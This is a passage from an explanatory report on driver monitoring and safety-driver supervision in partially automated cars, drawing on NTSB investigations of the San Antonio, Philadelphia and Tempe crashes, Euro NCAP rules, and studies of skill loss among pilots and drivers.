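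After five seconds, the car shows a message and sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, the chime comes three seconds after the message. If she still doesn't look up, the sound becomes continuous and the car adds an alert she can feel. Finally, it brakes to 10 km/h or to a stop. Looking at the windscreen for just 0.2 seconds resets the timer.

Driver monitoring systems can make errors at several steps. Drivers look away either by turning their heads, which researchers call owl glances, or by moving only their eyes, which they call lizard glances. Biondi, Horrey and Donmez (2023), in *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*, describe a study of everyday driving in which lizard glances were far more common, so a system that tracks only the head will miss most glances. They also cite an American Automobile Association test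 of four production systems. None was fully accurate, but the two with cameras did better than the two that relied on steering. In another study they describe, four algorithms correctly identified the state of undistracted drivers only about half the time.

Dark sunglasses or a long fringe can also hide the driver's eyes from the camera. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), part of a European programme that rates new cars for safety, requires the car to inform the driver within ten seconds if this stops the monitor working. To earn points, the monitor must also work for all skin tones, for drivers aged about 16 to 80, and in light ranging from bright daylight to near darkness.

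At Level 3, the driver is allowed to read, so the monitor should check that she is awake and able to respond to a takeover request, rather than time how long she looks away from the road. Closed eyes are the most obvious sign that she can't respond, and Euro NCAP counts a driver as asleep once their eyes have been closed for three seconds.

### The San Antonio crash

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Mach-E was travelling on Interstate 10 in San Antonio at about 75 mph (120 km/h) in hands-free BlueCruise. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered, and the Honda's driver died in the collision. The NTSB could not determine why the Honda had stopped, though its driver had a very high blood alcohol level.

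The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 400 m, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Another driver had already noticed it and changed lanes. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles above 65 mph, and the emergency braking did not react either, so avoiding the Honda depended on the driver.

He was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. The monitor alerted him 29 seconds before impact and again 8 seconds before, each time because he had looked away for at least five seconds. At the second alert, the Honda was about 267 m away, nearly four times the distance the Ford needed to stop. He must have looked up at least briefly, since the alerts did not escalate, but he soon looked back at the screen. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

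### Running the glances through two rules

The car recorded where he looked during the last five seconds. The table shows how each glance affected Ford's timer and a running total of the time he spent looking away from the road.

| Where he looked | Duration | Ford's timer at the end of the glance | Total time away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s | 0 | 1.4 s |
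| Central screen | 1.6 s | 1.6 s | 3.0 s |
| Road | 0.4 s | 0 | 3.0 s |
| Central screen | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 4.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s | 0 | 4.0 s |

The driver spent 80% of the time looking at the screen, yet the timer never reached a third of the time needed to trigger an alert. The monitor classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Under this rule, a driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this for the whole trip without an alert. At 120 km/h, the car would travel about 163 m between glances.

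Euro NCAP also counts repeated short glances away from the road, and treats a driver as distracted when they add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period. Under the protocol, this count resets only when the driver's attention returns for long enough to take in the situation fully, and Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) lets each manufacturer set its own reset time. The NTSB says the reset requires a two-second look at the road, but the protocol does not give that figure.

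The four seconds in the table are too few to trigger this rule, but the NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, well over the limit. It added five to eight seconds to those four seconds for each of the two earlier alerts. This slightly overstates the total because the first of those alerts came 29 seconds before impact, so most of the glance that caused it fell outside the 30 seconds. Counting only the part of that glance within the 30 seconds gives a total of at least 10 to 13 seconds, which still reaches the limit.

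The timing of an alert would have depended on where he looked between the recorded glances. If he never looked at the road for two seconds straight, the count would have reached 10 between 14 and 8 seconds before impact, no later than Ford's alert. But if he looked at the road for two seconds between the two long glances, the count would have restarted. Based only on the recorded glances, it would then have reached 10 about 2.6 seconds before impact, or not at all. Another two-second look after the later alert would have prevented any further alert.

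Euro NCAP's limit on single long glances would more certainly have made a difference. It requires an alert after three to four seconds, which would have come 9 to 13 seconds before impact. Ford's alert at eight seconds was still early enough for an attentive driver to stop, but this driver needed to look for longer after it made him look up.

### Why a brief look is not enough

A driver recognises that a vehicle ahead is stationary mainly by how quickly its image grows. Starting from 267 m away, the Honda would have appeared to grow by only 5% during a 0.4-second glance, but by a third over two seconds. A two-second reset is therefore much closer to what the driver needs than a 0.2-second one, although even a long look doesn't guarantee that she understands the scene.

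Laboratory studies cited by the NTSB also suggest that a very short look is enough to detect a hazard only when people expect one. When half the video clips contained a hazard, younger viewers needed about a quarter of a second to reach 80% accuracy, and older viewers needed almost half a second. In the dashcam study by Anna Kosovicheva and her colleagues, viewers missed 57% of hazards when only one clip in a hundred contained one.

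How long a driver looks away also matters. In a simulator experiment by William Horrey and Christopher Wickens, a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds ahead just after drivers looked back at the road. Those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of two seconds to respond and crashed more often. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds, and none crashed.

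The San Antonio driver had even less time. At 120 km/h, the car needed about 70 m to stop under full braking. It covered that distance in 2.1 seconds, so he had to brake at least that long before impact. The last look that could have let him stop ended 3.2 seconds before impact, leaving him 1.1 seconds to understand what he had seen and reach the brake.

Gaze can also mislead even when the driver looks for long enough. Some drivers on the Swedish test track hit an obstacle they were watching, and a monitor based only on gaze would have rated many of them as attentive.

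### The Philadelphia crash

Eight days after the San Antonio crash, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise hit a stopped Hyundai Elantra on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The Elantra's driver had pulled up behind a broken-down Toyota Prius to help. He and the Prius driver died. The Mach-E was going 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, and the NTSB estimates that its driver's blood alcohol was about twice the legal limit.

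The monitor had alerted her once, 26 seconds earlier. For the last five seconds, it recorded that she was looking at the windscreen and rated her attentive with high confidence. The NTSB found that the system could not distinguish attention to the road from attention to a nearby object in the driver's line of sight. The agency concluded that her phone, the effects of alcohol and her reliance on the automation had probably distracted her.

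A stricter glance rule would not have produced an alert in those five seconds, because the gaze data showed nothing wrong. The monitor was also not designed to detect alcohol or drowsiness. Ford's separate drowsiness feature detects irregular steering by the driver, so it does not work during hands-free driving.

Speeding made the lapse harder to recover from. The road's curve and crest left a clear view of at least 160 m, which gave her about five seconds to react at 71 mph. At the speed limit, she would have had almost eight seconds.

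### What regulators and rating bodies require

| Body | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Compulsory for all new cars since July 2026 | Gaze monitoring and distraction warnings, in manual and Level 2 driving |
| Euro NCAP | Voluntary, but counts towards a car's rating | Long and repeated glances, phone use, impairment, sleep and unresponsive drivers |
| IIHS | Voluntary rating of Level 2 systems | Accuracy of eye and head tracking, detection of a phone-like object, resistance to tampering |
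| US government | No federal performance standard | Research in progress |

The EU first required driver distraction alerts in new models in 2024, then extended the requirement to all new cars. *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* (Shu, 2026) describes direct driver monitoring as now standard in one of the world's largest car markets. The rule guarantees a warning but not an effective response, so designers of Level 2 systems should treat it as a minimum.

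Euro NCAP goes further by rewarding how the car responds as well as what it detects. For a long glance at something unrelated to driving, half the points are for warning the driver and half are for making the car's safety systems more sensitive. The monitor must be on at the start of every journey, and switching it off must take more than one button press.

Manufacturers supply much of the evidence for Euro NCAP's testing, and laboratories check a sample of it. Under the procedure, the tester normally drives without lane centring. The checks cover whether an alert comes at the right moment. They don't cover whether an ordinary driver then notices a hazard, so an assessor of a Level 2 system has to test that separately, with the automation on.

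In the United States, the NTSB asked for monitoring standards in 2020. NHTSA presented early results from its research in November 2025 but has not set a standard. NHTSA's voluntary guidelines for built-in screens recommend that no single glance last more than two seconds. All three of the San Antonio driver's final glances at the screen met that recommendation.

In April 2026 letters, NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require monitors that warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, distinguish looking at the road from looking at objects in front of the driver, and time their alerts to keep glances away short. It asked Ford to make the same changes in its new vehicles. NTSB can only recommend these changes.

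Good ratings are limited evidence of safety. IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other makers' systems, but they disagree about some vehicles.

### Predicting which drivers will crash

A monitor could look for patterns over a whole drive instead of timing individual glances. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues tried this in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) with 54 of the drivers from the Swedish test-track experiments. They looked at whether, during the half-hour of reliable automation, the drivers who later hit the obstacle behaved differently from those who avoided it.

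In the study, drivers who crashed tended to look less at the path ahead, respond slowly to attention reminders, and keep their gaze concentrated around the centre of the road. The last sign is the most surprising, because a simple timer counts a fixed stare as perfect attention. A driver who is actively supervising also checks mirrors and other traffic, so one who only stares ahead may not be taking much in.

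An algorithm that combined all three signs classified the drivers very accurately, and a car with an eye tracker could run it in real time. The approach is promising because it uses evidence that builds up before an emergency. It might have flagged the San Antonio driver, who had needed two reminders in 21 seconds. But algorithms often perform worse on people outside the group used to develop them, and this one was developed using Volvo employees.

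A larger share of the algorithm's warnings would be false where fewer drivers are at risk, as with alarms for rare errors. Suppose, with invented accuracy figures, that it flags 90% of drivers who would crash and 10% of those who would not. If 28% of drivers would crash, as in the test-track experiments without automatic braking, about 78% of the flagged drivers would be among them. If only 2% would crash, that share falls to about 16%. So many false warnings may be acceptable if the car responds by leaving a larger gap, but not if it switches off the automation.

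### False alerts and adaptation

A stricter monitor catches more distraction but also interrupts more drivers who are doing nothing wrong. For example, a driver checking a mirror before changing lanes has to look away from the road ahead. Euro NCAP therefore gives no points for warnings about glances at mirrors or instruments. For these glances, it rewards only a change in the safety systems, which the driver won't notice unless there is a hazard.

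Euro NCAP's testers also drive each car on public roads and note irrelevant alerts. Euro NCAP may withhold the points for a feature if drivers are likely to find it seriously annoying. This gives manufacturers a reason to reduce false alerts, but they could do so by making the monitor less sensitive. An assessor should therefore ask for the rates of both missed distraction and false alerts.

In cars that also intervene, Euro NCAP lets manufacturers suppress distraction warnings for the rest of a journey once the driver has acknowledged one. This may stop some people from switching the monitor off. But a driver who acknowledges a warning in the first minute could get no more warnings on a two-hour trip, which seems a poor trade-off for a Level 2 system.

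Drivers may also adapt to the monitor. If a short glance always clears the alert, they can learn to glance just enough to clear it while giving most of their attention to something else. They may also take the lack of an alert as confirmation that they are paying enough attention. The San Antonio glances would fit either explanation, though five seconds of data can't show whether the driver had learned such a habit. Biondi and colleagues call long-term adaptation an open question, so a one-afternoon trial is not enough. Designers should compare glances in the first week with those several months later to check whether looks at the road get shorter.

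### Privacy

A camera pointed at the driver's face can reveal much more than whether she is looking at the road. Ford requires drivers to agree to share data before they first use BlueCruise, but owners can opt out later and still use it. The shared data can include location, speed and alerts the driver received for looking away. Ford removes identifying details for general analysis, but can link data to an individual vehicle for an investigation.

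The car keeps gaze data and a single image of the driver only after a crash, hard braking or a similar event. This limits the intrusion on the driver's privacy, but the five seconds of data from before the San Antonio crash were too few to show how a 30-second rule would have performed. A designer could store gaze zones and times for the last 40 seconds, overwrite them continuously and keep no video. That would provide the missing evidence and reveal much less about the driver than a longer recording of her face.

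### Warning, slowing down or switching off

A warning is the mildest response, and it helps only if the driver then looks for long enough to understand the scene. The car can also prepare for a late reaction. Euro NCAP gives full points only if the collision warning or emergency braking acts at least 0.2 seconds earlier when the driver is distracted. This earlier timing must take effect within a second of the driver looking away. For short glances away, it must last until the driver has looked at the road for at least a second, so a series of 0.4-second looks at the road would not cancel it.

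At 120 km/h, a car travels about 7 m in 0.2 seconds, so the benefit is small but real. The method also doesn't annoy drivers who glance away harmlessly. But it depends on the car recognising the obstacle, so it would have made no difference in San Antonio.

Slowing down helps even when neither the car nor the driver has noticed a hazard. Suppose the Ford had begun slowing by 1 m/s every second at the alert eight seconds before impact, and continued until the driver looked at the road for two full seconds. If he never did, the car would have reached the Honda 1.3 seconds later, at about 87 km/h instead of 120 and with roughly half the kinetic energy. Slowing can be risky because a driver behind may not expect it, so the car should first check the traffic behind and then slow gently.

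Euro NCAP also awards points to cars that stop automatically when the driver is unresponsive. The car may warn her after three to four seconds, wait another three before classing her as unresponsive, and take up to five more to begin the manoeuvre. At 120 km/h, it could travel 400 m in that time. This is a sensible safeguard for a driver who has fallen ill, but it is far too slow to help when she has failed to see a stopped vehicle.

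A lockout, which makes the automation unavailable for the rest of the trip, is a stronger deterrent. Tivesten and colleagues suggest switching the function off, or reducing its performance, when a driver is not sufficiently engaged. However, switching it off immediately would give control to a driver who has just shown that she isn't watching the road. A mistaken lockout would also inconvenience the driver much more than an unnecessary chime, so a lockout needs stronger evidence of inattention.

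For a Level 2 car, a reasonable sequence is to warn the driver after about three seconds of looking away, require a two-second look at the road to clear the warning, and slow gently if she soon needs another warning. If the pattern continues, the car can end hands-free driving once she is looking ahead and steering, and keep it off until the next trip. The monitor should stay on afterwards, because a driver who loses the automation for using her phone may pick it up again while driving by hand. Ford's monitor worked only while BlueCruise was engaged.

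## Preserving the skill needed for a rare intervention

A driver who is watching the road when the automation fails still has to know what to do. She needs some skills that fade without practice, as Bainbridge argued, and others that most drivers never learned. Practice can preserve only the skills a driver already has, so a designer should consider the two kinds separately.

| Skill | Have most drivers learned it? | Is it likely to fade? |
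|---|---|---|
| Steering and braking in ordinary traffic | Yes, over years | Slowly, especially if they still do some driving by hand |
| Reading hazards, such as a pedestrian about to step out | Yes, though unevenly | Probably faster, if they stop looking for hazards while supervising |
| Judging when the automation is wrong | Rarely, because driving by hand never calls for it | There is little to lose |
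| Emergency manoeuvres, such as full braking or swerving at speed | Rarely | There is little to lose |

### Carry-over from an automated drive

Drivers tend to follow other cars more closely just after automated driving, which is easy to mistake for a loss of skill. In a German simulator experiment published in 2014, 19 people drove by hand behind another car, then spent 33 km in an automated convoy at 100 km/h, just 0.3 seconds behind the car in front. Their average gap when driving by hand fell from 2.7 seconds before the convoy to 2.1 seconds after it. A comparison group that drove by hand throughout did not shorten its gap in this way. The effect wore off after about 10 km, or six minutes.

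*Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?* (Louw, Goncalves and colleagues, 2020) found a similar change in 28 drivers at Leeds. The average gap fell from 3.78 seconds before automation to 2.7 seconds afterwards, or from about 68 m to 48 m at 40 mph. The gap shrank more after the car had followed at 0.5 seconds than after it had followed at 1.5 seconds. It made no difference whether drivers had been free to watch the road, as at Level 2, or had been doing a task on a touchscreen, as at Level 3.

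The Leeds study had no group that drove by hand throughout, so part of the drop may come from drivers getting used to the simulator. The initial gap was also unusually long compared with the 1.2 to 2.5 seconds drivers typically keep on real roads. But familiarity with the simulator doesn't explain why the shorter automated gap had the larger effect.

Neither experiment shows lasting skill loss. The automated drives took 5 to 20 minutes, and the researchers measured following distance soon afterwards. Drivers also choose their following distance, so a driver who has got used to a short gap may still be able to brake as well as ever, though with less room. The German researchers also measured how much drivers weaved in their lane, which is a more direct measure of skill. Weaving increased after the convoy, but it also increased in the comparison group.

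To reduce the carry-over, Louw and colleagues recommend that automated cars keep longer gaps and warn drivers who follow too closely after taking over.

### Evidence from long-term use

To show long-term skill loss, researchers would have to test people's manual driving before they start using automation and again after months of use, and compare them with similar people who didn't use it. Everyone would also need to drive by hand for a while before the second test, so that any carry-over from using automation wears off. Nobody appears to have published such a study of Level 2 or Level 3 drivers as of 2026.

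The multi-week studies by Strayer and colleagues and by Reagan and colleagues measured drivers' attention, distraction and whether they kept their hands on the wheel, but not their skill. *User Experience and Behavioural Adaptation* did ask 16 Level 2 users about their driving skills in an online survey.

*Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) reports the most recent evidence on everyday drivers, from telephone interviews with 60 Australians. The skill loss they described was mostly in parking. One man said his wife could no longer reverse park properly in a loan car without a camera. Another driver had got so used to blind-spot indicators that, in a car without them, the lack of a signal seemed to mean that nothing was there.

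Interviews can't measure how much anyone's driving changed, and a reversing camera is very different from automated steering. The blind-spot example is more worrying than the parking example, because checking for other vehicles is part of catching an automation error. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes an ongoing project at Macquarie University in Australia on skill decay in several kinds of automated work. For now, designers have to rely mainly on evidence from other fields.

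### What airline pilots kept and lost

The best evidence comes from aviation. In a study published in 1971, researchers trained pilots to fly on instruments, had them stop flying for four months, and then tested them. The pilots still controlled the aircraft well, but they had become significantly worse at thinking tasks such as recalling procedures and keeping track of their position.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked for the same pattern in pilots who fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation. They tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator with various systems switched off.

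The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, although only two of the 16 said they practised at least sometimes without the autopilot or the flight director, which shows a pilot how to steer. When all 16 flew an arrival without either aid, they left the assigned course once in 48 opportunities. They missed the assigned speed 15% of the time, compared with 8% on full autopilot, but the difference was not significant.

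Navigation went much worse. Without the computer that normally handles it, only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. They could still operate the older navigation equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that would have warned the pilots. These were therefore silent failures.

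| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator was off | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

Almost every pilot noticed each failure, but many still followed the faulty instrument. When the airspeed reading was false, half of them set off the stall warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times.

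Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their thinking skills if they closely follow what the automation is doing. That is plausible, but pilots who were inattentive that day might have done worse anyway. The study also didn't test the same pilots earlier, so it can't show how much skill each had lost.

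Medicine offers some weaker evidence. After hospitals introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies, experienced doctors found growths in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the study covered only 19 doctors, that the patients differed between the two periods, and that other measures of detection did not fall significantly.

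### How far the pilot results apply to drivers

The study of pilots suggests that drivers will still be able to steer long after they have become slow at working out what has gone wrong. This is the main lesson for car design, because most of the obvious remedies, such as more time at the wheel, give drivers practice at steering rather than at diagnosing problems.

The comparison with pilots is less secure in other respects. Drivers may lose less skill than the pilots did, because most still read hazards whenever they drive by hand, whereas none of the pilots had recently practised the older way of navigating. But Casner and colleagues warn that hand-flying skills last only if pilots first learn them well. Someone who learns to drive with the automation on may never reach that level, a concern one of the Australian drivers also raised.

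Drivers also have less time than pilots to recover from a poor start. Downes notes that, unlike pilots, they don't have to retrain when they get new automation.

### Required manual driving

One remedy is for the car to make its driver drive by hand some of the time, but nobody has established how much practice she would need. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) lists the minimum practice that US regulators require in other fields. Airline pilots need three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days, and reactor operators need at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter. The paper also cites a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew an approach by hand than total experience was.

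Manual practice mainly preserves drivers' steering and braking, the skills likely to last longest even without practice. It also exercises their ability to read hazards, particularly in towns, but not to perform emergency manoeuvres or judge the automation.

Practising by hand exposes drivers to the ordinary risks of driving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 drivers each use automation for 200 hours a year. The automation makes a dangerous error every 50,000 hours and drivers miss half of them, causing 200 crashes a year. When driving by hand, they crash once every 20,000 hours. If they drove 10% of their hours by hand, they would have 100 crashes a year while practising. To avoid an overall increase, they would have to catch 72% of the remaining automation errors instead of 50%. If they drove only 2% by hand, or four hours a year each, catching 54% would be enough.

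A small amount of manual driving practice is therefore much easier to justify, and many drivers already do more than that on roads where the automation doesn't work. The car should count those hours before prompting the driver to practice more. A manufacturer could build this into the software, and a vehicle regulator could require it. Either should also keep records of how much people drive manually. The US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly by hand more often, but government auditors found three years later that the agency lacked a good way to determine how often they did.

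### Simulator refreshers

A simulator lets drivers practise without risk on the road. It is best suited to thinking skills, and Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that computer-based simulators can maintain these skills in pilots. Drivers could use a desktop version to practise reading hazards and recognising failures, though it can't reproduce the feel of full braking.

The right interval depends on how fast the skill fades, which nobody has measured in drivers. Gan and Gan give a way to calculate the reserve that people need if they lose a fixed share of a skill in each period. Applied to refreshers, it becomes

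skill needed after a refresher = skill needed in an emergency / (share kept each year)^(years between refreshers).

If drivers lost 10% of their skill each year, a refresher every three years would have to leave them 37% above the level they need in an emergency, so that they didn't fall below it before the next one. A refresher every ten years would have to leave them at almost three times that level, which is hardly realistic.

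Licensing authorities could require refreshers. *Is it inevitable that our driving skills reduce over time?* (Tso, 2026) reports that New Zealand's Automobile Association suggests adding short ones to licence renewal, with lower fees as an incentive. However, renewals may be too far apart for a skill that fades quickly. Carmakers could offer training at purchase, but George Nasser, one of the Macquarie researchers, thinks it is unrealistic to expect buyers to take it.

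Software can also make practice more efficient. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, developed a form of shared control that guides learners towards situations where they have the most to learn. For each situation, it estimates

room to learn = expected score with help − expected score without help.

The difference is small when a situation is too easy or too hard. When it is large, the software gives less help so that learners can see the results of their own actions. In tests with 60 people on simulated racing and parallel parking, learners' unassisted skill improved up to seven times as much as with ordinary shared control, and they had half as many collisions as those who practised alone. The participants were learning new skills, so experienced drivers trying to keep old ones may gain less. Guiding a car towards difficult situations is also unsuitable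 for public roads.

### Practice with injected failures

In this kind of practice, an instructor makes the automation fail in a simulator or on a closed track. Of these remedies, only this one directly teaches drivers to judge when the automation is wrong, but the failures have to vary. Seven of Casner's 16 pilots said their airline training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the failures no better than the others, which may be because the training covered only a few familiar failures.

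A Dutch simulator experiment published in 2018 tested the effect of varied practice on 20 airline pilots. All practised engine and rudder failures for about half an hour. Half knew what would fail and repeated the same failure several times. The others got the failures in mixed order, with different timing and wind, and often didn't know what would fail. All the pilots then flew a surprise test in which an engine and the rudder both weakened. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice.

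During practice, the pilots who practised varied failures took longer to identify them, so a trainer who judged the two programmes by performance in training would probably have chosen the worse one. Varied practice made little difference when the airspeed reading failed, which neither group had practised. The test came soon after the practice, so the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

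A week of rehearsed takeovers has the same weakness as predictable practice. In the five-day commuting study by Large and colleagues, drivers got much better at steering after a takeover. On the first day, they drifted more than 2 m to the left on average and were still outside their lane ten seconds later. By the fourth and fifth days, they stayed in their lane. They may have improved partly because they got used to the simulator, which they also drove by hand for about ten minutes a day.

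But the car announced every takeover. Even the emergency on the fourth day came with an alarm and ten seconds' notice, in sparse traffic and with no need to change lanes. The drivers practised putting down their phones and steadying the car when told to. If a car follows an old lane marking without sounding an alarm, the driver has to notice the error and work out which way to steer. The drivers practised neither skill that week, and they may have learned to expect an alarm.

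A reasonable first test would give drivers half an hour of practice with varied failures, then repeat the session some months later to measure how much skill they have kept. Some failures should be unexpected. According to a study for EASA, the European aviation regulator, startled pilots can abandon well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind. Manufacturers could require a session before they unlock hands-free driving, and regulators could make that requirement a condition of approval. Paid operators are easier to reach because their employers can schedule the training.

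### Designs that need less skill

A car can also make up for skills that its driver doesn't have. Brake assist, for example, applies full braking when a driver hits the pedal quickly but not hard enough. Shared control reduces the need to regain the feel of the steering, since the driver never stops steering. Designers could let drivers respond to failures in ways they already know, so that pressing the brake is always safe and never switches off the steering without warning.

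This approach requires no practice or extra manual driving. Regulators can require it in every new car, which makes it more dependable than asking millions of people to train. But the driver still has to notice the error and start to respond.

Better assistance may also leave people with less skill to fall back on. Gan and Gan modelled an organisation that decides how much to spend on maintaining its staff's ability to check work without an automated checker. With the best checker, the organisation caught 99.3% of errors while the checker worked but only 21.5% when it first failed, because it had stopped paying for practice. With the least informative checker, the figures were 86.8% and 75.0%. These figures come from a model, not real workplaces, but designers should not rely on a skill as a backup if their system removes the need for it.

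## Organising the work of safety drivers and remote operators

A company that employs its operators can choose who does the job, train them for weeks, limit their hours, film them at work and replace them, which a carmaker can't do with private drivers. But paid operators also watch for much longer. Uber's test drivers could drive for up to ten hours a day, and people get worse at detecting rare events within the first half-hour. As engineers improve the software, its errors also become rarer and harder to notice.

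### Why a safety driver's job gets harder

Bloomfield and colleagues described how fixing the errors drivers report leaves the ones they tend to miss. This would happen even if drivers stayed just as alert.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet makes 1,000 dangerous errors in its first year. Drivers catch 95% of the 900 easy ones and 20% of the 100 hard ones. Engineers permanently fix every error the drivers catch, and the rest recur the next year.

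| Year | Easy errors | Hard errors | Share drivers catch | Errors drivers miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 88% | 125 |
| 2 | 45 | 80 | 47% | 66 |
| 3 | 2 | 64 | 23% | 51 |

Interventions fall from 875 to 15, but missed errors fall by only 59%. The drivers are as good at catching each kind of error as they were at the start. A manager who counts only interventions would wrongly think the cars had become almost 60 times safer.

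In practice, engineers also find errors in logs and simulations, which would slow this effect. A company can check for it by recording how it found each error. If a growing share appears only in the logs, the safety drivers are becoming a weaker safeguard and the company should stop relying on them to catch those errors.

### The Tempe crash

The best-documented failure of a safety driver involved an error that was fairly easy to see. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crossing, in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds.

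| Seconds before impact | Automation | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
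| 1.5 | Classes her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classes her as a bicycle in the car's path, and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the driver takes over | Starts to steer |

The sensors worked, but each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. The software was also not designed to account for people crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing, although Uber trained its safety drivers to watch for them.

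Careful selection and training did not keep the driver watching the road. She was streaming a television show on her phone. She had spent 34% of the car's moving time on public roads looking down, including 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road one lap earlier. Investigators found no sign of fatigue or impairment. She had completed three weeks of training, driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and received a performance award a few months before.

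The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The pedestrian would have come into that driver's normal view 3.9 seconds before impact, as the car left a curve 74 m away. The NTSB calculated that this left the driver 1.9 seconds to start braking hard. It seems to have subtracted all of the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop, but while stopping, a car covers only about half the distance it would at constant speed. The formula used earlier for a stopped car gives about 2.6 seconds.

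Even 2.6 seconds leaves little margin, since people who get no takeover request take about 2.4 seconds on average to respond. Uber's drivers were supposed to keep a foot over the brake, which should have made them faster, and late braking would still have reduced the impact speed. The NTSB's conclusion is therefore reasonable, but Uber could not have counted on every attentive driver to stop in time.

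### Decisions that weakened detection

Several of Uber's decisions increased its reliance on the driver, while others made her less reliable.

| Decision | Effect on detection |
|---|---|
| Switch off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking, because the two systems' radars could interfere and their braking commands could conflict | Removed a separate machine detector |
| Hold back hard braking for a second, without an alert, to avoid reacting violently to false alarms | Left the driver to notice the emergency unprompted |
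| Brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision | Gave up the chance to make the impact less severe |
| Expect drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent | Gave drivers a reason to wait when the car behaved oddly |
| Replace the second crew member with a tablet | Removed a second observer and gave the driver another reason to look away |
| Check cabin video rarely, usually after someone reported a violation | Let phone use continue unnoticed |

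Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber's engineers had a technical problem with running both systems, but they solved it after the crash by changing their radar's frequency and setting rules for which system had priority.

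Until autumn 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber decided that the tablet made recording simple enough for the driver to do alone, which let the company run more test cars. Other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, kept two people in the car (Fortune, 2019). A second employee, partly occupied with the laptop, might not have seen the pedestrian either, but would probably have noticed a television show playing in the car.

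Uber also knew that some drivers used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them on cabin video, then retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's video before the crash.

Random checks of driver video would have taken little time. A reviewer who looked at ten random frames from the moving part of her final trip would, on average, have found her looking down in three or four. Even if all 254 of Uber's Tempe drivers had worked on the same day, checking ten frames for each driver at three seconds a frame would have taken about two hours. A driver looking down could be looking at the tablet, so reviewers could have used the frames only to choose which videos to watch in full.

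### Advising a car or driving it

Robotaxi companies now rely on remote operators to help in situations that a driverless car's software cannot confidently handle. In early 2026, Aurora (2026) and six other companies described this work in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. Six of the seven said their staff only give advice, such as approving a plan or suggesting a path around an obstruction, while the car does all the driving.

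Tesla also lets remote staff drive, but only as a last resort. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, though it said in February that it had used the tool only in training.

Delay matters most when someone is driving remotely. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), a report based on the letters and follow-up questions, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Motional reported delays of 300 milliseconds from the car to the operator and 80 milliseconds back. Its remote operators don't drive the cars, but if they did, a car would travel 1.7 m at 10 mph, or 5 m at 30 mph, between recording an image and receiving a command based on it. The operator's reaction time would add to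 that distance, so a low speed limit is an essential safeguard.

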